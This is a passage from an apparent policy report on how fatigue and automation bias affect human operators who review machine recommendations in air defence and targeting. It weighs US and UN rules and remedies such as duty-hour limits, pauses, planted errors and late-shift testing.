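None of these experiments combines serious strain, a weapons task and wrong advice from a machine, and no published experiment appears to do so. The cadets identified military aircraft, but in a survey that took about 12 minutes and did not tire them. Holbrook's participants made simulated decisions to kill, but Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures. The people who worked at night were repairing a life-support system.

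Trained crews could do better than these volunteers, because they know their equipment and real lives depend on their decisions. They could also do worse. A crew may have used a system for months without seeing it fail, which is a much stronger reason for complacency than 36 correct diagnoses in a simulator. One night without sleep also differs from the cumulative exhaustion that investigators reported at Tower 22. A student can make an extra effort for four hours and then go to bed, but a soldier near the end of a deployment may not be able to repeat that effort every night.

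The volunteers were also free to disagree with the machine, and in most of the experiments on military tasks they had to give their own answer before they saw its advice. Someone who works through a target list sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one, so these experiments could easily understate how often real reviewers defer.

Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the organisation has made the mistake, not the operator. They think this applies to Gaza. They consider the early reports of checks lasting only seconds probably wrong, and attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The officers' testimony suggests that both explanations could be true, since an army that accepts a known error rate has little reason to require long checks.

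An experiment on real crews would have to be much larger than the German one. Suppose rested operators follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time, as the cadets did, and exhaustion doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 245 independent decisions on wrong advice from rested operators and another 245 from exhausted ones. They should also run the test with and without a deadline, because a deadline may leave no time for the extra checking that protected the tired students.

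## Rules and remedies for operator strain

In the experiments on sleep loss, tired people checked a machine's advice carefully when they had time. Rules could protect that time and the operator's sleep, as airline regulations already do for pilots. US policy on autonomous weapons and the drafts from the UN talks deal mostly with the weapon and its displays. They call for clear interfaces and realistic testing but do not limit an operator's hours or the number of decisions one person has to make.

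### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons appears to still be in force, pending the update the president ordered in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite news reports that it does.

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no standard for the condition of the person exercising that judgment. It defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Sari, 2026). Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the services must test weapons in realistic conditions. A trial with a fresh crew in the second hour of its shift could probably satisfy both requirements.

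The directive covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that select targets automatically, according to an annotated edition by the think tank CNAS (2023). It probably does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, so its rule on interfaces may not protect an operator working through a target list.

### The UN texts

The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on the text from 2024 to 2026. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes several measures that would help a strained operator. Under the draft, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", train operators, run realistic simulations and act against automation bias "as much as possible".

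The draft also calls for limits on the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. This is the closest it comes to limiting workload, but the limit applies to the weapon, so one person could still supervise ten of them. Most of these measures are also only recommendations. *Box IV* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked states to turn the part on testing, training and automation bias into legal requirements.

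The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can find, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a system's capabilities are what matter. A Patriot battery therefore seems to qualify even when its crew has chosen semi-automatic mode.

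A program such as Lavender does not engage targets by itself. But the lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording could cover parts of a network that merely might contribute to an autonomous attack. It is unclear whether states intended this.

The December draft called on states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026), the chair said that understanding was "difficult to ensure", so the text would instead call on states to ensure that the weapon "can be understood". This late change matters for operators because the Patriot launchers of 2003 would have met the new standard, even though the tactical director misunderstood them.

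Drafters also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Greece told the United Nations meeting that it preferred the old wording but could accept the new one, because it was clear from the text that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to modify both nouns. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

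On 21 November, states agreed to further talks to develop rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

### What the United States and the Red Cross want

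In March 2026, US delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. They argued that existing law does not require fixed standards of control and that such standards could restrict legitimate weapons. "Good faith" is a weak safeguard against strain, because an exhausted operator can be sincere and still make a mistake. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* apparently believed that the airliner his ship shot down was an attacking F-14. "Care" might add more protection if it included the care a commander takes in staffing a watch.

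The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a binding treaty. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the measures on human control and the requirement to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments", which the ICRC considers essential to making control meaningful. The paper also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but it did not ask for limits on operators' hours.

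The restriction on targets could still reduce strain, because an operator would no longer have to judge whether soldiers are using a particular bus today. It would not have helped the crews in this report who mistook one kind of aircraft for another.

### Duty hours in aviation

US law limits how long an airline pilot may work. Under rules in force since 2014, a two-pilot passenger crew that reports at 1 a.m. may stay on duty for at most nine hours, while a crew that reports at 8 a.m. and makes one or two flights may work for 14. The airline may not assign a longer duty, and the pilot may not accept one. Pilots must have ten hours of rest before duty, including the chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. Each pilot must also affirm before the flight that they are fit to fly.

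Before regulators certify an airliner, aviation law requires the manufacturer to show how many pilots the aircraft needs, considering "the workload on individual crewmembers", and to show that the crew can use the controls.

| Rule or proposal | Rested operator | Tested interface | Limit on tasks per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Understandable displays and realistic testing | No |
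| UN draft, December 2025 | No | Recommended | No, only on a weapon's engagements |
| Red Cross paper, August 2026 | No | Realistic testing of the weapon | No |
| US rules for passenger airliners | Yes | Yes | Minimum crew based on workload |

Armed forces have some duty-hour rules. The US Air Force has long required 12 hours off before flying duty, including an opportunity for eight hours of sleep, though commanders can grant waivers. Predator crews were still exhausted, largely because there were too few of them and their shifts kept changing. Limiting the length of a single shift does little to fix understaffing or changing schedules.

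### Enforceable conditions on the operator

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues for the same standard in US defence policy. Applying this standard requires a way to tell whether an operator has control. Limits on hours and on cases per reviewer could provide part of it. Their advantage is that an inspector can check a roster before anyone dies, whereas it usually becomes clear only afterwards whether a captain's judgment was sound.

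Such limits may already have a legal basis. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. A commander who keeps an exhausted reviewer at work while a rested one is available has arguably not met this requirement.

One objection to limits on working hours is that a ship's crew can't stop defending it from missiles when their hours run out, whereas an airline can cancel a flight. Aviation law lets a crew exceed its limit by up to two hours when something unforeseen happens, and the airline must report any excess over 30 minutes to the regulator within ten days. A similar rule would suit target review well, because commanders can usually postpone a planned strike on a building. It would suit air defence less well, but it would still create a record of how often crews worked past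 the limit.

Another objection is that rest would not have prevented most of the errors in the cases above, such as the wrong database entry for the school in Minab.

### Judgment over the life of the weapon

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, begins an article for West Point's Modern War Institute with an imagined strike. A Reaper drone detects an enemy vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts its operator for permission to fire. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires by itself with one second left, killing six civilians. Trabucco argues that whether this operator had control is the wrong question, because designers built the drone to be able to fire without an answer and a planner chose to use the drone there.

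This lifecycle view places human judgment in the weapon's design, in the planning of operations and in the attack itself. Its best argument is that people will "struggle to keep up or stay vigilant", so leaving every safeguard to the last person in the sequence is unwise. A planner has days to decide and can send the drone over open sea or desert instead of a town. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, likewise wants the Pentagon to rethink human involvement and works through particular missions, such as protecting a position or denying terrain to an enemy.

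But the people upstream also make mistakes. Designers chose the Patriot classification criteria that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and the entry for the Minab school had not been kept up to date. When many people share the judgment, each may assume that someone else has done the checking, as some staff did with Maven. Trabucco does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control. Operators also still have substantial work under this approach, such as authorising updates and ending an attack, so they still need to be fit.

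### More judgment in the machine

A third response is that engineers should build more of the judgment into the software if people are unreliable at overriding machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks attacks that violate its programmed rules. Fatigue and the desire for revenge do not affect software, and it could check every target against a list of schools and hospitals, however many targets there are in a day. Some military lawyers add that the law requires attacks to comply with its rules but does not require a human to make each decision.

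Software in the F-16 is an encouraging precedent. If a pilot blacks out and the jet is about to hit the ground, the software takes over and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots.

Software can measure the distance to the ground much more reliably than it can tell whether a man is a fighter. Any mistake in a judgment written into software is also repeated wherever the software runs. Programmed safeguards can fail too, as the Gettysburg's automatic block on firing at friendly aircraft did.

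What the software may do by itself therefore matters, because letting it open fire removes a check, while letting it only withhold fire adds one to the human's decision. This favours programmed restraint for strikes on buildings, where wrongly blocking an attack usually just delays it. The case for restraint is weaker in missile defence, where wrongly blocking a shot can get the crew killed.

### Shorter shifts

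The best evidence on shift limits comes from hospitals. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported in 2004 that interns in a Boston hospital's intensive care units made serious errors 36% more often when their schedule included shifts of at least 24 hours than when it did not.

A larger trial by Landrigan's group in six children's intensive care units, published in 2020, found the opposite. Doctors in training made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule with shorter shifts and 79 on the schedule with long ones. But those on shorter shifts had more patients each, 8.8 compared with 6.7, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Cutting hours without adding staff can therefore reduce fatigue but leave each person with too much work.

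Tower 22 cut its night shifts from 12 hours to eight. Covering a whole day with eight-hour shifts takes three crews instead of two and adds a third handover. An extra handover is a risk because the incoming crew may not learn of a problem, as when the Gettysburg's new watch did not know about the faulty identification system. A standard handover procedure reduces this risk. When nine hospitals introduced one with training and a written summary, medical errors fell by 23%.

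Short naps can help when nobody is available to take over for the rest of a shift. In a NASA trial on long-haul flights, pilots with a planned 40-minute rest slept for about 26 minutes. During the last 90 minutes of flight, the 12 pilots who had rested had 34 brief lapses towards sleep (about three each), compared with 120 among nine pilots who had not rested (about 13 each). Someone must cover the position during the nap and for a while afterwards, since people perform badly just after waking.

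### Clearer displays

A better display lets the operator find a fact in fewer steps, as the Navy's prototype did after the Vincennes shootdown. It can also show how far to trust the machine at that moment. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots a simulated aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence level as it changed stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response.

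For a target list, the equivalent might be the date of the latest image and a note of which checks nobody has done. Both would have been relevant in Minab. But every addition gives the operator more to read, and a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. Wording can also influence the decision. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to a 95% chance that a target is hostile than to a 5% chance that it is not.

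Designers can shift the burden on operators as well as reduce it. A simpler screen may put the evidence against a target behind another menu, and a headset may make the wearer sick. The Army's dispute over measurable user acceptance of its IVAS headset is a reason to agree on a passing standard before testing.

### A pause before approval

A pause is meant to keep people from approving automatically. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions with 199 people who used AI advice to make meals healthier. Participants had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. As a group, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were just shown the advice with an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that busy staff would look for ways around them.

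Experience in surgery suggests that making a pause compulsory may not make it effective. When eight hospitals around the world adopted a checklist that requires the team to stop and confirm details such as the patient and the operation, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists under a provincial mandate, the rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. One plausible reason is that some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Ontario hospitals also had less room to improve.

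If the only safeguard were a timer, reviewers would probably wait it out and then approve targets without scrutiny, as before. A better rule would make them record what they think a building is before the software shows its answer. If this took 30 seconds per target, it would add more than eight hours of work for 1,000 targets. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not spare 30 seconds for this step.

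### Planted errors

Airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they spotted them. Reviewers of target lists usually lack such practice at finding errors and don't know how many they miss.

People miss errors in large part because errors are rare. In a laboratory search for tools among other objects, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in one image in 100. Planting errors makes them less rare. In an experiment with the life-support simulator, people who had seen the decision aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. Some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

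Planting wrong recommendations adds to reviewers' work. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets a day and ten are wrong. Planting another 100 wrong ones would raise the share of errors from 1% to 10% (110 ÷ 1,100). At 4.8 minutes each, reviewing the planted ones would take eight hours, or one reviewer's whole shift.

The danger is much worse in a live system, where the test could cause an attack on a real school if the software fails to remove a planted target after someone approves it. Crews might also dismiss a genuine warning as another test. These are strong reasons to plant errors in exercises instead, or in a copy of the queue with no connection to weapons.

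### Software that takes over when the operator is overloaded

Software can estimate workload from heart rate, brain activity or the number of open tasks, and take over some of the work when the estimate gets too high. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) tested this with people controlling simulated drones. A neural network used bodily signals to detect overload, and help given at those moments improved performance more than help given at random moments. The help was more effective still when the researchers set the threshold for each person.

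The operator then has to wear the sensors and keep track of what the software is doing. Unexpected changes of control can be dangerous, as the confusion over Patriot's launcher settings showed. The operator also gets the work back later, perhaps without knowing what happened in the meantime. Some tired students in the German experiment had trouble with that switch.

If the software takes over approvals from a strained operator, it removes human judgment when the operator is least able to supervise the software. It would be safer to let it handle routes and routine messages, or to slow the flow of new recommendations. In a planned air campaign, the only drawback of slowing the flow is delay, though commanders in a hurry may not accept it.

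### A test late in the shift

A test office could measure how much control operators have, and how much they lose through strain, by giving them wrong recommendations near the end of a realistic shift. The US directive already calls for realistic testing, so the Pentagon's testing office probably wouldn't need a new law to do this.

The office would use crews from ordinary units, with their usual equipment, instructions and roster. Suppose 30 crews each review 20 recommendations in the second hour of a day shift, after a good night's sleep, and another 20 in the 11th hour of a night shift, after several nights on duty. In each set of 20, two recommendations are wrong, and the crew has access to evidence of the error, such as a recent photograph of a playground. Half the crews do the night test first, and the office varies which set of targets each crew reviews at night, so that neither practice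 nor an easier set explains the result. Before the test, each crew works through hours of correct recommendations, as it would in service. The results below are invented.

| Result | Rested, second hour | Night shift, 11th hour |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved, of 540 | 513 (95%) | 513 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations approved, of 60 | 12 (20%) | 24 (40%) |
| Score (share of right approved minus share of wrong approved) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
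| Total approved, of 600 | 525 (87.5%) | 537 (89.5%) |

In this example, the tired crews let through twice as many errors, although their approval rate rose by only two percentage points. Rested crews missed 12 errors, which points to problems with the display, the training or the instructions. The tired crews' 12 additional misses come from the conditions of the night shift. Lengthening shifts for rested reviewers or shortening them for tired reviewers would not prevent the first 12.

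The office should repeat the test with a deadline and record whether reviewers opened the contrary evidence, because those who did not open it need a different remedy from those who read it and misunderstood it.

Even if crews caught all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be almost 5% at the usual 95% confidence level (roughly 3 ÷ 60). Showing that crews miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 planted errors with no misses, and more if the same crews were tested on several of them.

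Testing at several points in the shift would help commanders set time limits for a particular job. If reviewers' scores held steady for eight hours and then dropped, commanders would have good reason to end the shift at eight hours. A crew whose scores dropped after four hours would need relief sooner.
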